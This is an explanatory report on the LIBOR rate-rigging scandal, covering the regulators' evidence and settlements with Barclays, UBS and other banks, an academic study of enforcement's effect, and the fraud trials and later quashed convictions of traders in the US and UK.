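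The CFTC also sent requests to the banks, starting in the autumn of 2008. The auditors found no evidence that the British regulator was considering its own inquiries before the CFTC approached it in June 2008. The British regulator opened formal investigations only after May 2009, once banks had given it clear information about misconduct. The public heard little about any of this until March 2011, when UBS disclosed that it had received American subpoenas.

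## What did the regulators' cases find, and on what evidence?

On June 27, 2012, Barclays became the first bank to settle. It agreed to pay $200 million to the CFTC, $160 million to the US Department of Justice and £59.5 million to the Financial Services Authority, a total of about $450 million. The three authorities published long extracts from the bank's emails, chats and phone calls, in which traders asked for submissions that suited them and managers ordered low ones.

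The CFTC began asking about LIBOR in April 2008, and compliance staff at Barclays knew of its investigation by October. The Financial Services Authority, the British regulator, said the bank did not tell it until November 2009 that a senior manager had given an instruction on October 29, 2008, to lower the bank's submissions. Derivatives traders were still making requests to submitters in 2009. On May 20 of that year, a EURIBOR submitter finally refused one, explaining that compliance "would have a real issue with that".

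### The requests at Barclays

The British regulator documented at least 173 requests for dollar LIBOR, 58 for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR, made by at least 14 traders between January 2005 and June 2009. There were fewer messages than requests, because the regulator counted a message asking for a high three-month and a low six-month rate as two requests, and usually counted a message that named no tenor as three. Traders also asked in person, and many of those requests probably left no record.

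The regulator checked whether the submitters had complied by comparing Barclays' submission and its place in the ranking on the day of a request with those of the day before.

| Rate and period | Requests examined | Submission consistent | Unclear | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar LIBOR, January 2006 to August 2007 | 111 | about 70% | 16% | 14% |
| EURIBOR, February 2006 to June 2008 | 42 | 86% | 2% | 12% |

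Some submissions would have moved in the requested direction without any request, and the regulator published no comparison with ordinary days. For a rough comparison, Youle's figures show that about 59% of the panel's three-month dollar submissions changed from one day to the next. If rises and falls were equally common, an unrelated submission would have moved in the requested direction about 30% of the time. Barclays' 70% is far above that, although the regulator may have counted some unchanged submissions as consistent with requests, which would raise the share expected by chance.

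The messages are better evidence, because submitters sometimes said what they would otherwise have submitted. In March 2006 one told a trader that he would submit a three-month dollar rate ending in 92.5, and that without the request he would have submitted "93 at least". That June a EURIBOR submitter saw offers at 2.90% and 3.05% and said he would submit 2.89% and 3.04%, although he would normally go a tick above the offers. If a tick was one basis point, the request lowered each submission by two basis points.

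The submitters gave the regulator different accounts. One admitted moving figures by a basis point or two, but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he submitted. Another believed market data could justify his submissions even on days when he might have taken a request into account. A third denied taking requests into account.

Managers knew about some of these requests. In February 2008 a trader complained to his manager that the submitter's figure was the highest on the panel and was "killing us", and the manager told him to have the submitter put in a low one. In its 2012 order against the bank, *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*, the CFTC found that no trader had tried to hide the requests from supervisors.

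### Two months of preparation

Barclays' traders also made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks between February 2006 and October 2007. Of these, 56 concerned EURIBOR, over which a single bank had little influence because the panel was large.

In the most elaborate plan, a senior euro trader at Barclays worked from December 2006 to lower three-month EURIBOR on March 19, 2007, when the quarterly futures contracts settled. He told a trader at another bank that he would hold 80,000 futures contracts. Each contract covered a three-month deposit of €1 million, so a fall of one basis point was worth €25 per contract, or €2 million on the whole position.

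He asked his own submitter and traders at several other banks for low figures. He also tried to influence the loan market that the submitters were watching. When he learned that day that a colleague was bidding for three-month cash, which could have pushed the rate up, he contacted the colleague, and Barclays stopped bidding.

The next day he told an accomplice that he believed he had influenced five other banks. The regulators quoted this claim but did not confirm it. They also read an earlier instant message in which he demanded secrecy from another trader.

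Barclays' submission was public, and at least one outsider questioned it. On March 19 a hedge fund trader told the Barclays trader who had arranged the submission that the bank had set its three-month figure very low, and that "it doesn't look very professional".

### Keeping below the parapet

Regulators also found that senior managers in Barclays' treasury gave submitters lowballing instructions after the press coverage of September 2007. The managers told them not to stick the bank's "head above the parapet", which the CFTC found meant staying within about ten basis points of the other banks.

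The senior dollar submitter objected repeatedly. After his superiors overruled him on the conference call of November 29, 2007, the most senior manager on the call agreed to take the matter "upstairs". The next day, the submitter heard that the bank would stay within bounds. On December 4 he wrote to his supervisor that he had submitted 5.30% for one-month dollars while Barclays was paying 5.40%, and that he would have submitted about 5.45% if the choice had been his. He worried that the bank was contributing "patently false rates".

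This email led the compliance department to call the British regulator two days later. The caller complained about other banks and described Barclays' figures as reasonable. He did not mention that managers were overruling the submitter. On March 5, 2008, the regulator asked what Barclays was paying to borrow for one year. The submitter meant to answer LIBOR plus 20 basis points, but a manager preferred "zero or something", and Barclays told the regulator that it was paying LIBOR.

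After Lehman Brothers failed, the gap grew between the rates the bank paid to borrow and the rates it submitted. On September 18, 2008, the submitter planned to submit a one-month rate of 4.75% because he had borrowed at that rate, but then agreed to submit 4.50%. In its settlement announcement, the CFTC (2012) quoted him telling his supervisor in October that he would bring his submissions into line "reluctantly, gradually and artificially".

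The British regulator said the origin of the instructions was unclear and attributed them to less senior managers reacting to their superiors' worries about the press, while the CFTC called them a directive from senior management. The reply from "upstairs" supports the CFTC's account, but it is one manager's report of what his superiors had decided.

The CFTC treated the traders' requests as both attempted manipulation and false reporting. It treated the lowballing only as false reporting, because it found no evidence that Barclays had lowered its figures to move the published rate. Neither regulator had to prove that LIBOR had changed, and the Financial Services Authority wrote only of a risk that it might. They therefore did not have to work out what LIBOR would have been if everyone had been honest, which the economists had been unable to do.

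### Why Barclays cooperated first

The Department of Justice (2012) said in a letter to Barclays' lawyers that the bank was the first to cooperate in a meaningful way, that it had disclosed facts the government did not know, and that it had helped more than any other institution had by then. The British regulator thought its own investigation would have taken much longer without Barclays' cooperation.

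Barclays' reasons for cooperating are not on record, but it benefited from doing so. The Department of Justice agreed not to prosecute the bank for its submissions if it committed no further crimes for two years and continued to help. The British regulator took 30% off a fine of £85 million for early settlement. The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU, later spared Barclays a fine of about €690 million, more than the total it paid in June 2012, because it had revealed the EURIBOR cartel.

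Barclays' early admission brought it bad publicity, since no other bank admitted anything for almost six months. Its chairman and chief executive resigned. The Department of Justice's promise not to prosecute covered only the bank, so its traders and submitters could still be prosecuted on the evidence it had handed over.

### UBS and the yen brokers

UBS settled in December 2012 for about $1.5 billion, more than three times as much as Barclays. Most of the case concerned yen LIBOR and one senior trader in particular. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 6472-12*, he and other UBS employees made about 2,000 requests in emails and chats over three years, on 75% of the days the bank submitted yen rates. Some of his efforts lasted weeks and had names, such as "the Turn Campaign" and "Operation 6m".

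He made more than 450 requests in 2007 alone, according to the British regulator's findings reported in InvestmentNews' *UBS hit with $1.5 billion fine for Libor rigging*. He wanted to move three-month yen LIBOR on the dates when his large positions came due. He approached UBS's own submitters, people he knew at other panel banks, and brokers, who arranged deals between banks for a commission.

Brokers were useful to the trader because submitters relied on them for information about the market. Persuading a friend at another bank could influence one submission at most, but a broker who gave several banks a low prediction might lower several submissions on the same morning, even though the submitters believed they were answering honestly. The CFTC found that the trader had enlisted at least five brokers.

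UBS rewarded brokers partly through wash trades, which are pairs of deals that cancel each other out. A trader would enter a swap through a broker and immediately enter the opposite swap through the same broker, leaving the bank with no new position and no risk, but owing the broker a commission. UBS traders did this at least nine times through one firm, which earned more than £170,000. TradeArabia's *How UBS manipulated interest rates* also lists payments to brokers of £15,000 a quarter for at least 18 months, or at least £90,000 in total.

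On September 18, 2008, three days after Lehman's collapse, a UBS trader was recorded telling a broker he was "a man of my word" and promising a deal that would earn the broker $50,000 or $100,000 if he kept six-month yen LIBOR unchanged that day.

About 40 people at UBS, including 11 managers, made improper requests. At least five senior managers knew of the practice, and at least 70 more employees were included in the open chats and group emails where traders discussed it. *UBS fined £160 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR*, the announcement now published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also describes instructions to submit rates that would protect the bank's reputation, much like those at Barclays.

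The 2,000 requests did not necessarily lead to 2,000 false submissions by UBS. The Financial Services Authority noted that the recipients of some internal requests do not appear to have acted on them. The American total of 2,000 is also not directly comparable with the 257 at Barclays, because it includes requests to brokers and other banks.

In 2012 UBS avoided prosecution of its parent company by promising good behavior. In May 2015 the Department of Justice decided that the bank had broken that agreement. UBS then agreed to plead guilty over LIBOR and pay a further $203 million, according to the department's *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent Level Guilty Pleas*.

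### The later settlements

Other banks settled over the next few years. The bank totals in the table run to August 2017 and come from *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, which put the combined total for nine banks at almost $9 billion. These totals overlap with the European Commission's 2013 fines, so adding the rows together would count some fines twice.

| Bank or authority | Date of main settlement or decision | Sum | Conduct |
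|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Scotland | February 2013 | $1.1 billion | Trader requests on yen and Swiss franc LIBOR; collusion with other banks and brokers |
| Rabobank | October 2013 | $1.1 billion | Trader requests, mainly on dollar and yen LIBOR and EURIBOR |
| European Commission | December 2013 | €1.71 billion | Cartels in euro and yen interest rate derivatives |
| Lloyds | July 2014 | $0.4 billion | Trader requests; lowballing at HBOS, which Lloyds had bought |
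| Deutsche Bank | April 2015 | $3.5 billion | Trader requests on LIBOR in several currencies and on EURIBOR; misleading the British regulator |
| European Commission | December 2016 | €485 million | EURIBOR cartel: Crédit Agricole, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase |

The European Commission brought its cases under competition law, so it had to show that traders at different banks had coordinated. Traders' requests to colleagues at their own bank fell outside those cases. The Commission gave full immunity to the first participant to report a cartel. UBS reported the yen cartels and so avoided a fine of about €2.5 billion, more than it paid all the other authorities combined.

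This immunity rule makes a bank's fines a poor measure of its guilt. UBS paid less than half as much as Deutsche Bank, but it would have paid more without immunity. Penalties also depended on how early a bank settled and how much it cooperated with investigators.

### What the messages added

Most of the evidence came from the banks, which had kept years of emails and chats and recorded many phone calls. Lloyds began an internal investigation after the authorities contacted it, and then "collected, analyzed, and organized voluminous evidence" for them, according to the Department of Justice (2014). Barclays also arranged voluntary interviews with its staff.

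Barclays' half-basis-point cut on December 18, 2006, shows how much the regulators' cases added to the public record. In the published submissions, it appears as an ordinary one-day dip that left four banks with lower submissions than Barclays instead of ten.

Investigators found the explanation in the bank's files. On Thursday, December 14, a trader in New York emailed a submitter that his desk had a large three-month position and wanted Monday's rate as low as possible. The submitter told a colleague to comply. Two seconds later he set an electronic reminder for 11 a.m. on Monday that read "USD 3mth LIBOR DOWN". Investigators also learned from the email that the desk would gain from a lower rate, which economists could only guess.

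Public data had been more informative about lowballing, and the recordings allow a check on the Journal's estimate of it. On April 16, 2008, the day of the Journal's first article, Barclays' submitter told a manager that he would pay 2.98% for dollars but was going to submit 2.74%, a gap of 24 basis points, and that he was "as guilty as hell". The Journal's insurance method gave Barclays an average gap of about 30 basis points over the twelve weeks ending that day. One phone call can't validate an average, but the estimate was at least roughly the right size for this bank. For UBS, the one comparison with commercial paper had suggested that the same method's estimate was far too high.

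The recordings also showed the motive, which prices could not. A bank whose submission was 24 basis points too low might have been guessing badly in a thin market, and the same manager had given the British regulator roughly that explanation in March. But in the April 16 call he asked the submitter not to be "ten basis points above" the next bank.

The messages are an uneven record of what happened. Desks that made requests by email left hundreds of documents, while a trader who sat beside the submitter could ask aloud and might have left none. The banks also did much of the searching for these messages. A low count of requests could therefore mean that traders made few, that they made them without leaving a record, or that the search missed them.

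No trial tested these findings before the banks paid. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), Barclays agreed that the Department's account was true and accurate and promised not to contradict it in public. Apart from those admissions, it neither admitted nor denied the findings in the CFTC's order. A bank facing prosecution has strong reasons to accept an unfavorable account, and individual traders later disputed in court whether the same conduct was dishonest or even false. The quoted messages are still hard to explain away, especially those in which a submitter gives one figure and says he should be giving another.

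### Almost four years and ten months

The Wrightson ICAP newsletter and the Bloomberg article about Barclays both appeared on September 3, 2007. Barclays paid the first penalty almost four years and ten months later, which was four years and two months after the Journal's April 2008 article. Deutsche Bank did not settle until seven years after the Journal article.

The delay was even longer for the trader requests. The earliest that the British regulator counted at Barclays dated from January 2005, about seven and a half years before the settlement. Few outsiders had suspected such requests, and investigators found them during an inquiry that began with lowballing.

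Barclays could have found the traders' requests to submitters much sooner. In September 2007 a senior manager there warned that submitters should not know the traders' positions. Compliance staff considered separating the two groups but decided it was unnecessary. Two weeks later a submitter told a trader who was hoping for a high rate that he expected to go "four to five ticks higher".

Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009 and did no spot checks against its own transactions until May 2010. The regulator asked three managers the same question, who had been responsible for controls on the submitters' desk. Each gave a different answer, and none accepted that he had been responsible.

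These changes came more than two years before Barclays paid anything. The investigation had evidently begun to affect the bank well before the fine.

### Did enforcement change what banks submitted?

Gandhi, Golez, Jackwerth and Plazzi tried to measure that effect across the panel in *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (*Management Science*, 2019). The BBA's method of calculating LIBOR stayed the same until 2013, so new rules for the rate could not have caused any earlier change in the banks' behavior.

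They used submissions from 2001 to 2012 for one-, three- and six-month loans in dollars, sterling, yen and Swiss francs. They first estimated how much each bank stood to gain from a higher LIBOR, by relating its weekly share returns to changes in the rate over the previous half year:

$$\text{return}_i = \alpha + \beta_i\,\Delta\text{LIBOR} + \gamma_i\,\Delta(\text{submission}_i - \text{OIS}) + \text{controls}.$$

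OIS is the overnight indexed swap rate, a nearly riskless rate that the panel banks did not set. A positive $\beta_i$ suggests that the bank profits from a higher rate. The controls include the stock market's return and the bank's credit default swap price.

They then tested whether this exposure predicted the bank's average submission in the following month:

$$\text{submission}_{i,\text{next month}} = a + \lambda\beta_i + \text{controls}.$$

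An honest submission should not depend on the bank's positions, so $\lambda$ should be zero. Over the whole period it was positive. A bank with an exposure one standard deviation higher submitted about 0.07 basis points more, by the study's calculation. (The figures given for that calculation actually multiply to 0.06.)

The relationship appeared only before 2011. With both variables measured in standard deviations, $\lambda$ was 0.033 and statistically significant in the earlier years, but close to zero in 2011 and 2012. Before 2011, it was 0.059 for the five listed banks with the heaviest fines and an insignificant 0.017 for the rest. Afterwards, neither group showed significant signs of manipulation. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the threat of penalties and lost reputation can deter misconduct, even among banks that escape punishment.

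They also estimated that the manipulation added about $15.4 billion to the stock-market value of the five heavily fined banks from 2001 to 2010. Only $4.15 billion of that total came from each bank's own manipulation, and the rest came from manipulation by other banks. The study puts the five banks' penalties at $7.8 billion, though the penalties it lists add up to $7.2 billion.

On either figure, the fines exceeded what the banks gained from their own manipulation. But this comparison applies only to banks that regulators caught. A bank that thought it would gain $4.15 billion, and pay $7.8 billion if caught, would still have expected a profit if it put its chance of being caught below about 53%. Few bankers in 2006 can have thought the chance was anywhere near that high. Lawsuits and damage to reputation would lower the threshold, but neither was easy to foresee then.

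For five banks with American accounts, the study's measure of exposure had a correlation of only about 0.17 with an estimate from their balance sheets. The study also had no comparison group, because every panel bank faced the same threat from 2011. The later period lasted only two years, and the very low interest rates at the time may have changed both the banks' positions and their submissions.

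The timing at Barclays does not fit well with the explanation that investigators ended the manipulation. The CFTC found that dollar requests there were regular from mid-2005 to the fall of 2007 and sporadic afterwards. The decline therefore came before the CFTC asked its first question, and about three years before the study's dividing date. Moving that date by three months in either direction hardly changed the results, so the test cannot show when the behavior stopped. The study is better evidence that manipulation had faded by 2011 than that investigators were the reason.

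It also leaves open whether enforcement stopped lowballing. Gandhi and colleagues found signs of lowballing only in times of stress and among the weakest banks. The crisis was over by 2011, so banks had less reason to hide their borrowing costs whatever the regulators did.

Public knowledge of the investigation did not deter every trader. On April 8, 2011, three weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported that American authorities were investigating several banks, a trader at another firm asked a Barclays trader for a high three-month EURIBOR submission. The Barclays trader responded positively, and nobody reported the request to his manager or compliance.

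## Why were the traders' fraud convictions overturned?

The banks settled without a trial, so no court tested whether a trader's request made a submission false until prosecutors charged individuals with fraud. British juries convicted seven people, and a New York jury convicted two Deutsche Bank employees. Appeal courts have since overturned all nine convictions, but the American and British judges gave different reasons.

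### Twenty defendants

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), a British agency that investigates and prosecutes complex fraud, began criminal inquiries into LIBOR in 2012 and later extended them to EURIBOR. According to the UK Supreme Court, the SFO prosecuted 20 people between 2013 and 2019.

| Case | Convicted at trial | Pleaded guilty | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hayes, yen LIBOR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
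| Six brokers accused of helping Hayes | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Six Barclays employees, dollar LIBOR | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Six EURIBOR defendants | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A final EURIBOR defendant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 11 |

The brokers' acquittals in January 2016 did not contradict Hayes's conviction by a jury less than six months earlier, because the charges against him named 25 alleged conspirators. The acquittals still looked awkward for the SFO, since a conspiracy requires at least two people.

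Britain had no specific offence of manipulating a benchmark at the time, so the SFO charged everyone with conspiracy to defraud. This old judge-made offence requires an agreement between at least two people to cause somebody a loss dishonestly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, called it an "indefensible anomaly" in 2002 and recommended abolishing it, but the government kept it.

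The indictments alleged that the defendants had agreed to procure or make submissions that were "false or misleading" because the submissions were meant to benefit trading and ignored the proper basis for choosing a rate. But the intention to benefit trading is a motive, and a person can have a selfish motive for saying something true. Lord Leggatt later traced much of the trouble in these cases to the confusion between a selfish motive and a false statement.

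### Hayes, from arrest to release

Hayes traded yen interest rate derivatives in Tokyo from August 2006 to September 2010, first for UBS and then for Citigroup. In December 2012 American authorities filed a criminal complaint against him, and the SFO arrested him separately. To avoid extradition, he agreed to cooperate with the SFO and plead guilty in return for the prospect of a shorter sentence. The SFO interviewed him at length in the first half of 2013. The financial magazine IFR reports that he initially admitted acting dishonestly with others to profit from false submissions. In October he withdrew from the agreement, and in November he pleaded not guilty to all eight counts.

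At his trial in 2015, Hayes accepted that he had asked for submissions that suited his trades, but argued that a bank could often choose among several fair answers. In one of the SFO interviews, he had described a morning when a bank might borrow at 121, 122, 123, 124 or 125 (presumably 1.21% to 1.25%), depending on the time and the amount. If he asked for a low rate, he said, he meant that a submitter choosing between 123 and 124 should pick 123. He agreed that asking someone to submit 4% would have been wrong.

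The judge, Mr Justice Cooke, largely removed this defence in his written directions to the jury. He told them that, as a matter of law, a submission was not a genuine assessment of the bank's borrowing rate if the submitter had taken any account of trading advantage, even if he would have chosen the same figure anyway. The jury first had to decide whether Hayes had agreed to procure a rate that was meant to help his trading and was not the bank's genuine view. Hayes had already admitted seeking the advantage, which largely settled that question under the directions. The jury then had only to decide whether he had been dishonest. His lawyers had objected to the draft directions, but Cooke accepted only one trivial change.

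The jury convicted Hayes on all eight counts on August 3, 2015, after a 47-day trial. Cooke sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. He served five and a half years and left prison in January 2021, according to the CCRC's *Financial trader's convictions referred following complex review*. The CCRC is the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that can send a case back to the appeal courts. Hayes had applied to it in January 2017. In December 2021 it provisionally decided that it had no grounds to refer his case, but an American court ruling the next month led it to reverse that decision.

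### One true rate

Matthew Connolly, who sent the November 2005 email asking for a higher one-month rate, stood trial in New York with Gavin Black, a derivatives trader in Deutsche Bank's London office. In 2018 the jury convicted both men of conspiracy and of wire fraud, the American offence of using electronic communications in a scheme to defraud. The judge sentenced them to home confinement instead of prison, and fined Connolly $100,000 and Black $300,000.

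The prosecution argued that Deutsche Bank had one true borrowing rate for each tenor every morning. Its two main submitters, James King and Michael Curtler, kept a spreadsheet they called a "pricer", which took in live market data and had a column headed "LIBOR". Prosecutors told the jury that the honest figure was in that column until a trader asked for a different one. "You borrow at the lowest rate," one of them said in closing. "There's no range." Thomas Youle, the economist who had helped devise the test for submissions at the edge of the counted eight, testified as the government's expert that banks were understood to submit their "one best estimate".

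The submitters' testimony undermined this theory. King used the pricer mainly to set the rates at which his desk lent cash to other parts of the bank. He usually lent at about four basis points above what those units bid, and for a long time he submitted the same lending rates for LIBOR. But he and Curtler typed in many of the inputs by hand and adjusted the results, whether or not a trader had made a request. King also spoke to five brokers a day. He testified that he submitted the pricer's figure on some days, the brokers' figure on others, and sometimes a figure in between.

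The bank also paid different rates for different loans. King sometimes needed to borrow $20 billion to $25 billion in a day, and larger loans often carried higher rates. If one lender offered $500 million at one rate and another offered $1 billion at a higher one, the BBA's definition did not specify which rate to submit. Curtler said that in such a case he would borrow from both.

In January 2022 the Second Circuit reversed the convictions. The court reasoned that the BBA had asked what rate the bank "could" borrow at, so a rate at which the bank could have requested, received and accepted an offer was a true answer, "irrespective of its motivation". The prosecution therefore had to prove that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. King, Curtler and a third cooperating witness all said that helping the traders had been wrong, but none said the bank could not have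 borrowed at those rates.

The two wire fraud counts against Connolly show how demanding this test was. On Sunday, August 12, 2007, he asked for one-month LIBOR to be as low as possible for the next few days. On Monday the bank submitted 5.55%, five basis points below every other bank. But it had also submitted 5.55% on the previous business day, for which prosecutors had no evidence of a request. On Wednesday King told Connolly that LIBOR was "looking like 57", and the bank submitted 5.53%. The court replied that all 16 banks had submitted lower rates on Wednesday than on Monday. This answer is weaker because it does not explain why the submission was four basis points below King's figure. But King may have been predicting the published average rather than his bank's submission.

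The prosecution also argued that every submission implied that no trader had influenced it. The court rejected this because the BBA had told banks not to refer to one another's figures, but its instructions did not mention requests from a bank's own traders, which it banned only in 2013. The judges wrote that the defendants' conduct "may have violated any reasonable notion of fairness", but that the government had not proved fraud. They ordered acquittals, and the outstanding American case against Hayes was dropped.

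### What a submission states

The Criminal Cases Review Commission now had a reason to refer Hayes's case, and did so in July 2023. In October it also referred the case of Carlo Palombo, who had traded EURIBOR derivatives at Barclays. The jury at Palombo's first trial could not reach a verdict. A second jury convicted him in March 2019 by ten votes to two, and he received a four-year sentence.

The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals in 2024 with a new argument that resembled the American prosecutors' theory. The judges said that a bank offered rates from 2.50% to 2.53% will take the lowest, so its only proper submission is 2.50%. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the Supreme Court's unanimous judgment of July 23, 2025, agreed that this was right for a bank holding those offers. But a submitter usually had no offers and had to estimate what the bank would have paid if it had asked. A submitter who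 thought the answer lay between 2.50% and 2.53% could always submit 2.50% only by assuming that the bank would always get the lowest rate in that range.

Leggatt then considered how a submission could be false. An interest rate on its own is a number, and it can mislead only if someone presents it as something it is not. By submitting a rate, the submitter represents that it is his opinion of what the bank would have to pay. If he does not hold that opinion, he knows his submission is false, even though nobody could establish what the bank would have paid.

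In a criminal trial, the jury must decide what a submitter believed, because that is a question of fact. A trader's request is evidence from which jurors might well infer that the submitter did not believe his own figure, but Cooke had told them that the law required this conclusion. Leggatt tested Cooke's direction with the example of a submitter who honestly estimates 2.53%, then considers what would help his bank's trades and still submits 2.53%. He found it hard to see why that figure should count as false.

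None of this made the requests acceptable. Leggatt compared a submitter to a teacher who thinks an essay deserves between 75 and 80 marks, and gives it 80 because the parents have promised a reward for a high mark. Nobody would excuse the teacher just because 80 was within the fair range. Yet the teacher may sincerely believe that 80 is a fair mark. Likewise, a submitter can break the rules without misstating his opinion, but Cooke had treated breaking them as proof of a lie.

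At Palombo's trial, the judge relied on EURIBOR's Code of Conduct, which both sides had accepted was a contract under Belgian law. He ruled that the Code prohibited banks from considering trading advantage, although it did not mention the subject. Its main author, Nikolaus Bömcke, disagreed, saying in a witness statement that if two rates were equally appropriate, a bank could choose either for commercial reasons without making its submission false. The Supreme Court saw no reason to overturn the judge's reading of the Code, but Bömcke's evidence suggests that an honest banker could have misunderstood the rules.

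The judge also told jurors that the ban on considering trading advantage had always been "the law of England and Wales". The Supreme Court thought this would have made them think that submitters who helped traders were committing a crime, when at most their banks were breaching a Belgian contract. Unlike Hayes's jury, Palombo's had to find that he knew the proper basis for submissions. But the directions never made clear what he had to know, and the prosecution did not suggest that he had read the Code.

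The court quashed both men's convictions because it could not be sure that properly directed juries would have convicted them, though it said there was "ample evidence" on which such juries could have done so. In Hayes's case, much of that evidence came from his own interviews with the SFO.

Leggatt sharply criticized the appeal system. Hayes's lawyers had identified the error before the jury reached its verdict, but by 2024 the Court of Appeal had, by its own count, rejected the argument in five decisions.

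### Where the two courts disagree

The American test is whether the bank could have borrowed at the submitted rate, and the British test is whether the submitter believed it could. The table shows how these tests and Cooke's directions would apply on a hypothetical morning when lenders would charge the bank between 2.50% and 2.53%, depending on the amount.

| What the submitter does | Cooke's directions | Second Circuit | UK Supreme Court |
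|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 2.53%, notices that it suits a trader, and submits it | False | Not false | Not false if the jury accepts that he believed it |
| Thinks every rate in the range equally fair and picks 2.53% to help a trader | False | Not false | Not false if the jury accepts that he thought so |
| Believes 2.50% but submits 2.53% to help a trader | False | Not false | False |
| Believes 2.53% but submits 2.45% to make the bank look sound | False | False if prosecutors prove that it could not have borrowed at 2.45% | False |

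The courts disagree most clearly about the third case, which resembles Curtler's response to the November 2005 email. No evidence showed that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the slightly higher rate he submitted for Connolly's traders, so his submission was not fraud under the American test. But an English jury could have inferred from the emails that Curtler did not believe the higher figure.

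American prosecutors had argued that the submissions were "opinions not honestly held", which is close to the British test. The Second Circuit again answered that no witness had said the bank could not borrow at those rates. Hayes's lawyers accepted in the UK Supreme Court that the American approach was not English law. The American ruling led to Hayes's case being reopened, but he won it on a different argument.

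Leggatt made two objections to the American test. The first was that any bank can find someone willing to lend to it at more than the market rate, so a submission that was too high could never be false. Leggatt read the test more literally than the American judges did. They distinguished between rates the bank would accept and "inflated" ones it could pay only to its obvious detriment, though they did not explain where inflated rates begin. His second, stronger objection was that when no loans are taking place, prosecutors can hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that a bank could not have borrowed at a low rate.

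The British test avoids this problem but requires proof of what a submitter was thinking. That was possible with Curtler because he had written down one figure before submitting another. A more careful submitter would mention only the final figure, and if the range of fair estimates was wide that morning, he could say he had believed in it all along. A trader's intent is even harder to prove because he submits nothing himself. Prosecutors must show that he wanted the submitter to go beyond an honest opinion, and a message asking for a "low" rate does not prove that.

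### October 2026

The SFO decided that retrying Hayes and Palombo would not be in the public interest, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In August 2025 the five other men convicted by British juries applied to the Commission, which referred all five cases to the Court of Appeal. Hickman & Rose (2026), solicitors for three of them, reported the referral in January and said the SFO had already publicly conceded that the convictions were unsafe.

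The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five former Barclays traders on October 7, 2026. Alex Pabon and Jay Merchant had traded dollar derivatives in New York, and Jonathan Mathew had been a submitter and junior trader in London. These three had received sentences ranging from two to six and a half years. In the EURIBOR case, Philippe Moryoussef, a senior trader, had received eight years, and Colin Bermingham, who made Barclays' submissions, had received five. The CCRC (2026) found nothing to distinguish these cases from those of Hayes and Palombo. Its chair said that the misdirection of the juries and other legal errors had made the convictions unsafe. The court was due to give its full reasons on the afternoon of the ruling, according to La Télé's *La justice britannique annule les condamnations de cinq ex-traders Barclays* (2026).

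Two days later the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader. Bittar had pleaded guilty, so no jury had received the faulty directions in his case. Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* that Bittar argued he had pleaded guilty on the wrong legal basis. Lord Justice Edis said the court would give its reasons "at a later date", and no written reasons appear to have been published by early December.

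The order of events makes Bittar's argument easy to follow. His lawyers had led the effort to show that EURIBOR's Code allowed banks to consider their commercial interests. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading in January 2018, and he then pleaded guilty. At a trial, the judge would have told the jury that his main defence was wrong in law.

The other guilty plea came from Peter Johnson, a former senior banker at Barclays. He entered it in October 2014, but a court order kept it secret until the trial of his former colleagues was under way, according to Ridley's *Former Barclays banker pleaded guilty to Libor rigging*. There is no public sign that he has appealed, so his appears to be the only one of the nine British convictions still standing. He would find it harder to use Bittar's argument, at least in the same form, because Cooke's first ruling on these questions came in December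 2014, two months after Johnson's plea, and so cannot have been the reason he pleaded guilty.

### Does the 2012 offence close the gap?

Parliament made benchmark manipulation a specific offence in section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012, too late to apply to any of these cases. Under section 91(1), a person commits a crime by making a false or misleading statement in the course of arrangements for setting a benchmark, intending it to be used in setting the benchmark. The person must know that the statement is false or misleading, or be reckless about whether it is.

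This makes prosecution easier. A submitter acting alone can commit the offence, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that he meant to cause anyone a loss, and the wording doesn't make dishonesty a separate element. Recklessness means, roughly, taking an unreasonable risk that one knows about. It could cover a submitter who repeats yesterday's figure without checking the market, knowing that he has no idea whether it is still right.

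But the prosecution must still prove that the statement was false or misleading. If a submission is a statement of opinion, extending the offence to recklessness usually adds little, because people generally know what they believe. The submitter in the table's second row, who thinks every rate in the range equally fair and picks the convenient one, would have a defence under section 91(1) too. The offence covers the submitter in the third row, but conspiracy to defraud already covered him if he had agreed the false figure with someone else.

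The BBA's 2013 code may do more to close the gap. It barred staff outside the submission process from trying to influence submitters to benefit derivatives positions. The Second Circuit had refused to read a promise of independence into each submission because no such rule existed. Under the code, a prosecutor could argue that a submission implies that no trading position influenced it. A submission influenced by a trading position would then be misleading even if the figure was within the fair range, and the submitter would know it.

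The British judgment leaves room for this argument. Leggatt noted that the only false representation the SFO had identified was about the submitter's belief, so prosecutors in a later case could identify a different one. The argument appears to be untested, and a defendant could answer that submitting a rate asserts nothing beyond the rate, and that breaking an industry code is not in itself a crime. Leggatt doubted that even an agreement to breach a binding contract would be enough for conspiracy to defraud.

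### The settlements and the lowballing

After the rulings, the Financial Conduct Authority lifted its ban on Palombo working in the financial industry and dropped its proceedings against Hayes, because both actions had relied on the convictions. The banks' settlements were based instead on the banks' admissions and regulators' findings, under rules that did not require a trader to be convicted of fraud. Neither court was asked to review the settlements.

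The UK Supreme Court found that the British traders' trials had been unfair, and the SFO could have asked for new ones. Hickman & Rose call the decision an "acquittal", although the court did not find that the traders' requests were honest. Connolly and Black's position is stronger, because the American court held that the evidence against them could not support a conviction.

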